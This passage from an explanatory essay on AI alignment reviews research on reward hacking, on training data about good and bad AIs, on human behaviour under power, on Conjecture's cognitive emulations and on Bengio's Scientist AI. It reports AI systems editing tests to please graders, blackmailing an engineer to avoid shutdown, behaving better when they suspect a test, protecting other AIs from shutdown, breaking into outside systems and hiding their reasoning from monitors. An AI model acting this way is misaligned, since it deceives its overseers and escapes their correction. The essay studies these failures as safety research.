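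But conscientious work, like arithmetic, also helps in most environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over conscientiousness. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from graders that reward things a conscientious worker wouldn't do, like editing the tests. If developers could remove every such flaw, a reward-seeking model would lose that advantage. Such a model might still persist, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalise it for correctly anticipating a perfect grader.

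### Stories about AI in the training text

Bad conduct might come from human writing about AI as well as from reinforcement learning. Branwen raised this possibility in a story about a model that comes to play a villainous AI. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on different text about AI.

The researchers trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behave badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it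 loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions, so the researchers held back a set of textbook questions for which they had written no documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in training | Questions matched by documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
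| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time. The ordinary model was close to that rate, and bad examples changed it only slightly, with no effect on the held-back questions. This only weakly supports the fear that stories about villainous AIs make AIs behave badly. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-back questions. This is convenient for designers, because adding good examples is easier than finding and removing every bad one. Adding them lowered average performance on common tests of ability by at most four percentage points, and adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

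All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the further training consisted of imitating sample conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning for results. Choosing the right answer to a question about blackmail is also much easier than declining to blackmail someone in the middle of a long task.

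### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues studied why, in fictional tests in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, rather than accidental encouragement from later training. When Claude had to use tools to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from human text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

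If that diagnosis is right, the blackmail came from the imitation stage, and the remedy was more training. The researchers compared several kinds of training by the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations very like the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

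The researchers got the same result from 3 million tokens of advice conversations as from 85 million tokens of test-like examples. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. An earlier Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

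Teaching the advice also helped in more distant situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like examples, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such examples, so the training had hidden the problem more than it had solved it.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI sets boundaries or stays calm. The researchers chose this approach because a model's idea of a character draws heavily on human psychology, and they hoped that a character with healthy habits would respond to new situations as a healthy person might.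 They aren't sure the emphasis on mental health was necessary, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models that started out better stayed better. But that training rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

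### How far does good character carry over?

Reinforcement learning can also teach good conduct directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a range of other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After only 100 steps of training, the model did better in subjects it hadn't trained on and was harder to talk into playing a malicious character. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

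Anthropic researchers have since given a less hopeful account of such training in general. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation in July 2026.

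This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. They showed that some kinds of training carry over from giving advice to taking action, on three tests and a broader audit, in models from 2025. Lindsey was describing a developer's experience with much more capable models doing much more varied work, where a method that carries over further than other methods may still not carry over far enough.

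### Does the character persist or wear away?

One reading, in line with the persona selection model, is that later training refines a human-like character that the model already learned from text. This would explain why training on a little ethical advice can change behaviour in very different situations, since someone who gives thoughtful advice about a dilemma probably wouldn't resort to blackmail. It also fits the lasting effect of stories about good AIs. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger judged most current models to be pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want, though it would be close. But Hubinger remained very worried about future models.

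Anyone who favours this reading has to explain o3's behaviour. They could point out that the versions in the study had no safety training, and that people also care more about the grade than the subject, or keep promises only when the boss values it. That may be true, but it makes the reading much less reassuring, because the human-like character that survives training needn't be one that anybody would trust.

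The other reading is that training for results gradually replaces the character, much as Byrnes expects the influence of human text to become diluted in the sealed box. The model still sounds like a person because its graders reward that, but the grade increasingly determines what it does. This would explain why o3's honesty came to depend so heavily on the grader, why the change was specific to the grader, and how a model can do well on alignment tests and then misbehave elsewhere. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model decides to side with users because it thinks graders will reward that.

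This reading has more trouble explaining the advice experiment. A model that cared only about grades would have learned that its graders like ethical advice, which gives it no obvious reason to behave better when its own shutdown is at stake. A defender could say that the model learned that graders like ethical conduct everywhere, but the same could be said of almost any improvement, so this defense is weak without a test of what the model believes about its graders. The negative result on Olmo also needs an explanation, which might be the amount or kind of reinforcement learning it received.

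The evidence seems to favor the persistence reading for models whose later training mostly aimed at good conduct, and the erosion reading for models trained hard on results alone. Commercial models get both kinds of training, and the experiments provide little evidence about the combination. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning for results, and Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 on AI agents that had reduced alignment failures in other models, it said it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A more decisive experiment would give a model the advice, the documents and the stories, train it for results as heavily as a commercial model, and then use fake documents about its grader to see whether its honesty still depended on the grade.

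Reading a model's written reasoning takes less work, and it was informative for o3, whose reasoning often mentioned its graders openly. But this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can instead look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8 that found internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

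## Is human thinking a safe standard for something more powerful than a human?

Suppose the persistence reading is right, and a very capable AI keeps the character of an ordinary, fairly decent person through all its training. It would be about as safe as that person would be with the same abilities. People are fairly safe to live among, but a person who behaves badly is usually too weak to do much damage. It's hard to tell how much of anyone's harmlessness comes from good character rather than weakness, and a powerful AI could copy only the character.

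### The limits that a powerful machine would lack

A dishonest accountant can cheat only a few firms at a time, works perhaps ten hours a day, and retires after 40 years. Stealing on a large scale requires colleagues who ignore the theft, and any of them might report it. One person of bad character can do only limited harm because people are limited in strength, speed, lifespan and number, and depend on each other.

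A superhuman system would lack some or all of these limits. Its copies could work on thousands of firms day and night without ever retiring. Its independence from other people may matter most. Every tyrant so far has needed soldiers, clerks and farmers, who could desert, leak secrets or stop work. A system that could do all those jobs itself would not need their cooperation.

Even a perfect imitation would have this problem, because it would have the faults of the original and far more power to do harm with them. The same limits support the objection to Cohen and Hutter that a lack of ability, rather than a lack of will, has kept people from taking over the world.

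### One serious error in a million decisions

A person who makes 100 decisions a day that could go seriously wrong, and gets one in a million of them seriously wrong, makes a serious error about once in 27 years. Most people would call that person extremely reliable. A system with the same error rate that makes ten million such decisions a day makes ten serious errors every day. To go 27 years between errors, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

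The comparison is slightly unfair. The system does the work of 100,000 people, who would also make ten serious errors a day in total, so it is as safe per decision as they are. But identical copies can all make the same mistake at once, whereas people tend to make different mistakes at different times.

Suppose a bank asks three clerks to approve every large payment, and a good forgery has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling any one clerk. If the clerks judge independently, the chance that it fools all three is one in a billion. If the bank replaces the clerks with three copies of one model that always respond identically to the same document, a forgery that fools one copy fools them all. The chance is still one in 1,000, so the second and third approvals add no protection.

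Real copies are less alike than this, since they receive different information and usually generate their words partly at random. But a forger with access to the model could privately test thousands of versions on it and send the bank only one that works, which no one could do with a human clerk.

### Does power change how people behave?

So far, the error rate has stayed the same as power grows. For people, that may be too generous.

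Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, randomly appointed 162 business students as leaders. Each leader chose how to divide money with one or three student followers, who had no say. Every leader could keep a default split, choose a fairer one, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders could also gain 150 points while the followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that harmed the group.

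| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A feeling of power may be only part of the explanation. Leaders with four options also faced a larger temptation, and leaders with three followers could spread the same loss among them, so each victim lost 20 points instead of 60. But a powerful AI would also have more to gain and could spread the harm over millions of people.

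In a second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% named a harmful option, and the researchers told everyone this. They then gave some of the leaders more followers and, later, access to the most selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed a harmful choice, 47% of those with low power never made one in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. Leaders who scored higher on honesty in a personality test made fewer harmful choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. A designer who chose demonstrators for the honesty they showed in ordinary jobs might therefore learn little about how copies of them would use much greater power.

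These were small sums in a laboratory, but there is much related research. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines results from 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants and supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint. Less restraint can also be good, for example when shyness would otherwise stop someone from helping.

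*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) looked at kindness more directly. "State power" means a temporary feeling of power that researchers induce, for example by asking someone to remember being in charge. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, the feeling had no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating. But the effect depended on whether others could see what people did. Power made people kinder by 0.75 standard deviations in public and less kind by 0.37 in private, although the private estimate was not quite statistically significant.

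If that pattern is real, and an AI copies it, public tests would make the AI look better than it is. Similarly, the late version of o3 kept its promises far more often after learning that its grader rewarded honesty. However, only ten of the 106 results came from clearly public settings and 13 from clearly private ones, and other research conflicts with the pattern. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports that people who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous game. People in high-power roles were also more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm at a cost to their reputation.

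The research suggests that power changes people's behaviour, though it doesn't show that power makes everyone worse. The change seems to depend on temptation, visibility and the person, so how people behave under ordinary conditions is an unreliable guide to how they would behave with far more power.

### The record of rulers

Laboratory experiments give people power for an hour or so, while some kings held it for decades. Hereditary kings are also a better sample than modern dictators for studying how power affects people, because they were born into it. Dictators usually fought for power, so their crimes might show only that ruthless people seek it.

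In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs who ruled 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800 to find out how much a ruler's ability affected the state. Historians might rate a king as able simply because his reign went well, so the researchers used inbreeding, which affected ability but was otherwise unrelated to the state's success. Royal families married their relatives for generations without knowing that this harmed their children, and the more inbred rulers tended to be less able.

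By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability expanded their territory by 16% and its urban population by 14%, on average over all reigns. But where parliaments or other institutions substantially limited the monarch, the ruler's ability made almost no difference.

The study measured competence rather than kindness, and a larger kingdom did not benefit the neighbours who lost land. But it found that constraints on the person in charge made that person's qualities matter much less. A designer who copies someone into a position with few constraints cannot count on that protection, so the choice of person and any defects in the copy would matter a great deal.

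The worst cases come from the twentieth century. In *Power Kills*, Rummel estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and that absolutist regimes committed well over three-quarters of these murders. The total is very uncertain and could be as high as 360 million. Most historians who have worked in the Soviet archives would consider his figure of nearly 62 million for the Soviet Union much too high. The contrast between types of government is more robust. In his data, even the lowest total for authoritarian regimes is above the highest for democracies, and the lowest for totalitarian regimes is higher still.

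Rummel concluded that power itself causes mass killing. The data alone can't establish this, because wars and revolutions bring absolute rulers to power and also lead to mass killing. Rummel's statistical analysis did try to account for war and rebellion. Democracies also killed large numbers of people, mostly foreigners in wartime. According to Rummel, they used secrecy and censorship to hide it, which again suggests that people behave worse when others can't see or stop them.

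### How many people would be dangerous to copy?

Even if power changed nobody, some people would be a bad choice to imitate. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse and shallow emotions, often behind a normal or charming manner. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% had it. With the standard clinical checklist, the estimate was 1.2%.

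The lower figure is less reliable than it looks. The studies that used the checklist included 203 American managers and 224 Canadian men, and the Canadian study excluded men with antisocial personality disorder. Researchers also increasingly think of psychopathy as a matter of degree, so any percentage depends on the cutoff they choose, and many people above the cutoff never commit a crime.

Still, 1.2% is high enough to affect the choice of demonstrators. If a designer picked 100 adults at random, the chance of including at least one psychopath would be about 70%. Screening would help, but psychopaths can be charming and do well in interviews despite their lack of remorse. Sanz-García and colleagues also found higher rates in samples from organisations than among students or the general public, so a designer who recruited successful managers might do worse than one who recruited at random.

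A base model has no screening. Under a KL penalty with a budget of 10 nats, later training could make this rare character the usual one, just as it could with the one demonstrator in 1,000 who would commit fraud.

### The layers around human intelligence

Most people who could do serious harm never do, and character is only part of the reason. Baldi and Segerie, two AI researchers, describe human intelligence itself as a safety problem that evolution and society have handled with several layers of protection. They match each layer to something AI developers do or could do.

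| Layer | For people | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Inborn empathy and dislike of harming others | Designs with a built-in sense of morality, still an open problem |
| Parental | Examples, rewards and punishments | Training on demonstrations and people's ratings |
| Constitutional | A few explicit principles, such as the Ten Commandments | A short written set of principles |
| Legal | Detailed laws for each area of life | Detailed rules that a system looks up when they apply |
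| Social | People watching and correcting each other | AIs that monitor other AIs, with people monitoring them |
| Transparency | Disclosure and giving reasons | Written reasoning and tools for looking inside networks |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons and armies | Confinement, off switches and perhaps AI police |

The first three layers shape a person's character, and a good imitation might include the traits they produce. The other layers act on the person from outside. They work because any one person is much weaker than the rest of society, and because police and judges can usually understand what a suspect has done. A burglar who could outthink every detective, judge and legislator would have little to fear from the law, and might find profitable kinds of harm that nobody had thought to prohibit.

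Baldi and Segerie are fairly hopeful about the parallel. They point out that researchers can experiment on an artificial network much more freely than on a brain, and that developers control training data better than parents control a childhood. A designer could use both advantages before the system became powerful.

But Baldi and Segerie also say where the parallel fails. Developers can copy an AI quickly and exactly, and the copies can share what they learn and work together in ways that people cannot. Children learn skills and morals together over about 20 years, while developers train a base model first and align it afterwards, usually within about a year. Baldi and Segerie also note that neither nature nor upbringing has fully solved the alignment problem for people. They suggest that a complete solution might be undesirable, because people may need to be able to fight new enemies, including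 AI. It is reasonable to want humans to keep that ability, but it makes them an awkward model for a machine that people hope to control.

### Do machines inherit human failings?

A model trained to predict people learns to write threats, excuses and flattery, because people write them. It doesn't need hunger or a fear of death to produce what a hungry or frightened person would say. Bengio and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect imitators to show human drives such as self-preservation, and as part of their case for a different design.

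The same training also teaches restraint, since people often write about resisting temptation. But most of the people in the record lived within all of those layers of protection, so their behaviour fits both the rule "people don't steal" and the rule "people don't steal when someone might catch them". These rules give different predictions for a machine that nobody could catch. Few examples in the record show which rule is right, and many of those come from histories of emperors and dictators. A model that predicts people well might therefore act as emperors have if its inputs showed that it had an emperor's power.

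In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on self-preservation with 16 leading models. In one scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The affair was obviously there for the model to use, and Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to save itself. A model trained on fiction might have just continued the plot. In another version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea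 that the model was only playing along with a story it didn't believe. But Claude could also have behaved well because it recognised a safety test, and a model's stated belief doesn't always guide its actions.

If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude was falling back on dramatic stories about AIs, then it inherited a human idea of how machines behave, which isn't quite the same as inheriting a human failing. The two explanations are hard to separate because people usually give fictional AIs human motives.

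The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the models behaved worse than people would. Some people would surely blackmail a stranger to avoid dying that afternoon, and many others would forgive them. But few people ever face this choice, while developers routinely replace models, so an AI that shared this human reaction could commonly act on it even though people rarely do.

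Other human failings may matter even when nothing threatens the model. Atrocities have depended on ordinary people who went along with their neighbours or persuaded themselves that the victims deserved it. A model has no family to protect from angry neighbours, so it has one less reason to conform. But if a thousand copies have all learned the same convenient belief, there may be no dissenter among them.

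### Very few people would want extinction

Cohen and Hutter's second premise holds against much of this. Even the worst governments in Rummel's data wanted people to rule over. The Khmer Rouge killed over 31% of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and it still intended to govern the rest. This reply to the argument from removed limits depends less than any other on the machine being weak, because it concerns what people want. If the imitation stays faithful as its power grows, the reply also holds beyond human level.

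It applies mainly to extinction, though, and even a very small share of people willing to accept extinction could be too many. Suppose one person in 1,000 would accept it. If a designer copies one person chosen at random, the chance of having copied such a person is 0.1%, however many copies the designer makes. If the designer instead copies 1,000 different people, and each copy could cause extinction alone, the chance that at least one would accept it is about 63%.

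Some people defend imitation by pointing out that most human ambition is modest. Someone with ten million dollars has little reason to risk it all for ten trillion. In an online exchange about Cohen and Hutter's argument, one reader thought a good imitation would share this contentment and so never get close to controlling humanity. Another doubted it, and guessed that at least one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without anyone else's consent if they could. Nobody knows the true share. But contentment is weaker protection when power is easy to get, because a person who wouldn't risk a comfortable life for power might still take it if there were no risk.

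### Would many imitators check one another?

Imitators at human level would probably keep one another in check. New technology usually spreads to many owners, so there would be many imitators with different employers and purposes. If one began to steal, others could notice and report it, and none would be strong enough to defeat the rest. This is the social layer in Baldi and Segerie's scheme, and it has worked fairly well for people.

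It works less well if most of the imitators are copies of one model, for the same reason that the bank's second and third approvals added nothing. Using different demonstrators would help but would also make it more likely that at least one imitator is dangerous. So the effect of variety on people's safety depends on whether one bad imitator can do irreversible harm before the others stop it. It can't with most fraud, but it might with something like an engineered pandemic.

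Checks among superhuman imitators might not protect people. For long periods, the great powers of Europe kept any one of them from dominating the others while they conquered much of the rest of the world. Superhuman imitators could likewise restrain each other and still divide up what belongs to people, who would be too weak to take part in the balance of power. The imitators might care about people anyway, as decent humans would, but then people's safety would again depend on the imitators' character.

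### Are known failings easier to guard against?

Over thousands of years of dealing with greed, vanity, favouritism and lies, people have developed safeguards such as audits, term limits, separate branches of government and rules against judging one's own case. If an AI fails as people do, its overseers know roughly what to look for, but an AI with strange motives might fail in ways that no auditor has imagined. Carlsmith set out to answer this fear.

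This reply is strong at human level. A bank that used imitators of its clerks could keep most of its existing controls, as long as it found a substitute for independent second opinions. Designers could also use what is known about people and power. The experiments suggest keeping temptations small and actions visible, and the history of monarchs suggests never relying on the quality of one ruler.

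Most of these controls stop working when the auditor can no longer follow the accounts. Knowing that someone may lie helps only if there is some way to check what they say. If a superhuman system had ordinary human greed, its overseers might correctly guess its motive and still fail to see how it was acting on it, because its methods would be unfamiliar. Knowledge of human failings would be most useful earlier, while people can still decide how much power to give the system and can take it back.

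## Should designers aim for machines that think as people do?

If human safeguards work best on systems about as capable as people, designers could try to build AI that stays in that range. Conjecture proposed this in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would rather build AI without human drives. Carlsmith thinks an AI's likeness to people matters less than whether it reliably refuses to seize power. They disagree partly because copying human reasoning, copying human motives and matching human ability are different goals.

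### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture wants a cognitive emulation to play chess well for the same reasons a person does. Maia, the program that predicts players' moves, would not qualify as one, because its training rewards a correct prediction however the network reaches it. A cognitive emulation might detect that a knight is under attack, list three or four sensible replies and look a few turns ahead for each, in steps a chess teacher could follow.

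The designer copies the logic of human thought and can ignore how the brain implements it. One step might run on a neural network and another on ordinary code, as long as each performs the same function as the human step it replaces and no unexplained processing happens in the background.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how. This covers most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture expects to need some Magic, but wants as little as possible and wants designers to know exactly where it is. Its example is the programming language Rust, which by default prevents certain memory errors. A programmer who needs to bypass this protection must label that code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

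Designers who understand a system's parts should be able to predict what the whole system can do. They can't do this with ordinary language models. Conjecture points out that people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and a developer in that position can't know when a harmless system becomes dangerous. Laws and institutions also take human limits for granted. For example, a rule that a company must keep its records for seven years assumes that nobody can forge seven years of records overnight.

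Conjecture's test of success for cognitive emulations is that they should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without breaking it or changing much about how it behaves. Replacing three bank clerks with three identical emulations would fail this test, even if each emulation reasoned exactly like a clerk, because the bank relied on the clerks making different mistakes.

The emulation would leave out much of what motivates people. Conjecture thinks emotions, values and desires are mostly incidental to human reasoning, and that designers can largely separate them from it. It wants to keep the human ability to work hard at almost any goal, as people do when they spend months trying to finish a video game a second faster. It is a bold assumption that feelings can be separated from reasoning in this way. Boredom helps a scientist decide when to give up on an idea, and fear of embarrassment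 makes people check their work, so a designer who removed these feelings would need another way to produce the same behavior.

Conjecture claims that people know roughly where human thinking works and how badly it can fail. It doesn't claim that people are inherently safe, or that human reasoning would stay sound through a very long period of self-improvement. It sees cognitive emulations as a temporary measure that would speed up research on aligning stronger systems, ideally before anyone deployed a general AI.

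### Why not copy a brain?

Whole brain emulation is a more literal way to make a machine think like a person. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to capture how its cells affect each other, then simulate it on a computer. An accurate simulation would remember the person's childhood and make the decisions the person would make.

In Conjecture's view, people who consider a copied brain safe trust the copying process, since the copy is as much of a black box as the original. Trust in a cognitive emulation would have to come from understanding the finished system.

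Someone who has known a colleague for 30 years has evidence about how a faithful copy of that colleague would behave, and nobody has such evidence about a newly designed mind. But the colleague had a body, a family and no duplicates, so the copy, in different circumstances, might not behave the same way. It would also inherit the colleague's fear of death and response to power. A cognitive emulation might avoid those drives, but its designers would have no life history to judge it by if they had misunderstood one of its parts.

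Under either approach, keeping a system's reasoning at human level does not by itself limit what the system gets done. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and a designer could run many copies. Conjecture would also have to limit speed and the number of copies. It would have to limit what the parts can do together too, since a company of ordinary engineers can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone.

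### A goal without a method

The proposal's most obvious problem is that it doesn't explain how to build anything. Conjecture held back the technical details because it thought other companies were racing towards powerful AI. Readers asked for a concrete line of research, and one complained that the proposal listed desirable properties but left out the "how". AI researchers spent decades trying to build intelligence from parts they understood, and opaque neural networks overtook most of that work. Conjecture concedes that its path is slower. It compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work, with AlphaZero, which is in a sense simpler and plays far better.

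The slower path also has to attract users. One reader asked whether people would choose cognitive emulations over ordinary systems, or whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning the alternatives. Another thought the project would have made sense seven years earlier but had started too late. Someone replied that a rival team using a different technology joined the race to sequence the human genome nearly seven years after it began and finished at about the same time as the first team.

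That comparison looks less encouraging now than it did in 2023. The rival genome project had a faster method, whereas Conjecture was proposing a slower one. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so limiting it to human ability would mean giving up results that people badly want. Companies are unlikely to accept such a limit unless a law makes their competitors accept it too.

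Readers also disputed how well institutions keep people safe. Conjecture had written that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems at human level. One reader replied that we don't know how to build even a company whose leaders behave responsibly, and cited the AI race as an example. Another pointed out that food companies no longer routinely and knowingly poison their customers, a big improvement on Victorian times. A third answered that some food companies had started adding sesame, which can cause allergic reactions, so that nobody could hold them responsible for failing to keep it out.

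Food has become safer since Victorian times, but the improvement took more than a century of scandals and new laws. Society could tolerate learning that slowly because bad food harmed a limited number of people at a time. An AI's human-like failures are likewise easier to manage if they spread no faster than human ones.

### Is a model's written reasoning a human-like trace?

Many current models write out steps in ordinary language before they answer. These steps explain the answer only if the model relied on them. Because anyone can read the steps and they often resemble a person's, the method can look like a simple version of cognitive emulation even when the model did not rely on them.

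Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. A tester can change the 68 to 78 and let the model continue. If it answers 418, it is using the written steps. If it still answers 408, it may have computed the answer inside the network without using the written steps, or it may have corrected the mistake. The tester would need to try other changes to find out which.

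A written explanation can be human-like and still mislead, since people also give reasons that have little to do with why they acted. Some of what models write doesn't resemble human thought. Carlsmith gets a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange mind from the model reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in their work on scheming. In one passage, a model considering whether to cheat keeps repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions".

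Training can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. If a grader scores only the final answer, nothing keeps the written steps readable, and a model that can solve a problem without them relies on them less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without written steps, which is evidence against the hope that more capable models would be easier to follow.

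A designer could force a system to rely on its written steps. One copy of a model might write a single step, and a fresh copy, given only that step, would write the next. Any idea that the first copy didn't put into words would be lost, so the system would probably be slower and less capable. It would still need protection against hidden messages between the copies. But it would come closer to what Conjecture wants than a system that writes one long passage, which may or may not explain its answer.

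### The case against copying human drives

Bengio objects more to giving machines human motives than to giving them human reasoning, because machines that imitate people may also pick up drives such as self-preservation. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he adds that reinforcement learning gives a system separate reasons to stay in operation and gain control, since both help with almost any goal.

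In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio's main example was "peer-preservation", in which some AIs have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but thought it was very human. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was surprised that Bengio emphasized imitation so much, since companies put enormous effort into turning models into agents with explicit goals. Bengio said he worried about both.

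The example is suggestive, but Bengio has since offered another possible explanation. He wrote in September that AI agents have a reason to cooperate whenever their goals overlap. Reward-seeking is enough to produce this cooperation, without any human instinct. An agent might protect another because it expected help with its task. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish the two explanations.

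### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, which he and colleagues first set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). He founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to build it. LawZero says the design is inspired by an ideal scientist who understands the laws of nature but has no preference about how things turn out. Like Conjecture, LawZero wants to copy human reasoning without the drives, but it does not share Conjecture's proposal to stop at human ability.

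The core of the system is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. It learns from much the same raw text as a language model, but a preparation step turns most of that text into records of who said what, so "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello. Only a few statements, such as direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs, enter the data as facts.

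During training, the Predictor has to explain why people wrote what they wrote. One explanation it must consider for every recorded claim is that the claim is true. A thousand posts about a flat Earth might exist because the Earth is flat or because a thousand people share a false belief, and the second explanation fits the rest of the data much better.

A simple case shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose the Predictor starts out giving a food supplement a 10% chance of working, then reads 100 advertisements that praise it. If the company would have run the same advertisements either way, they are no evidence at all, and the probability stays at 10%. Now it reads about one clinical trial with a positive result. If such a trial succeeds 80% of the time when a supplement works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the new probability is

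(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

A base model asked to continue a page about the supplement might well write another advertisement, because one usually comes next on such pages.

For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true and uses those estimates in its final answer. The steps therefore affect the result, which deals with part of the problem with ordinary written reasoning. Training also penalises the system when its probabilities for the steps and the conclusion are inconsistent.

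Bengio and colleagues rule out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A developer choosing between saved versions of it must not compare how good their effects were in use, or even how many errors they made there. Data for a later training run may include a record of what happened, but only as more evidence about the world.

The Predictor doesn't act, so separate code has to query it and decide what to do with the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a system that proposes to install a software patch. A guardrail would first query the Predictor for the probability of various harms if the patch is installed. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent checks, so that one mistake by the Predictor isn't enough to cause an accident.

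### How the guardrail could let harm add up

The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more compared with withholding it. The log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of harm, and the designer sets the limit α. For example, an answer that raises the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 2.3.

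Limiting the risk that each answer adds does not limit the total risk. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to add at most α = 0.1, and the risk starts at one in a million. If every answer adds 0.05, the guardrail would approve all of them. If these increases add up, the risk would be about 0.5 after ten answers.

| Answers released | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a million |
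| 100 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| 200 | about 2% |
| 300 | about 77% |

Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the system's answers, but they leave the details to future work. The guardrail also depends on the assumption that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is reasonable for a chatbot but could be wrong for a system that controls a power station.

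### What the safety theorem depends on

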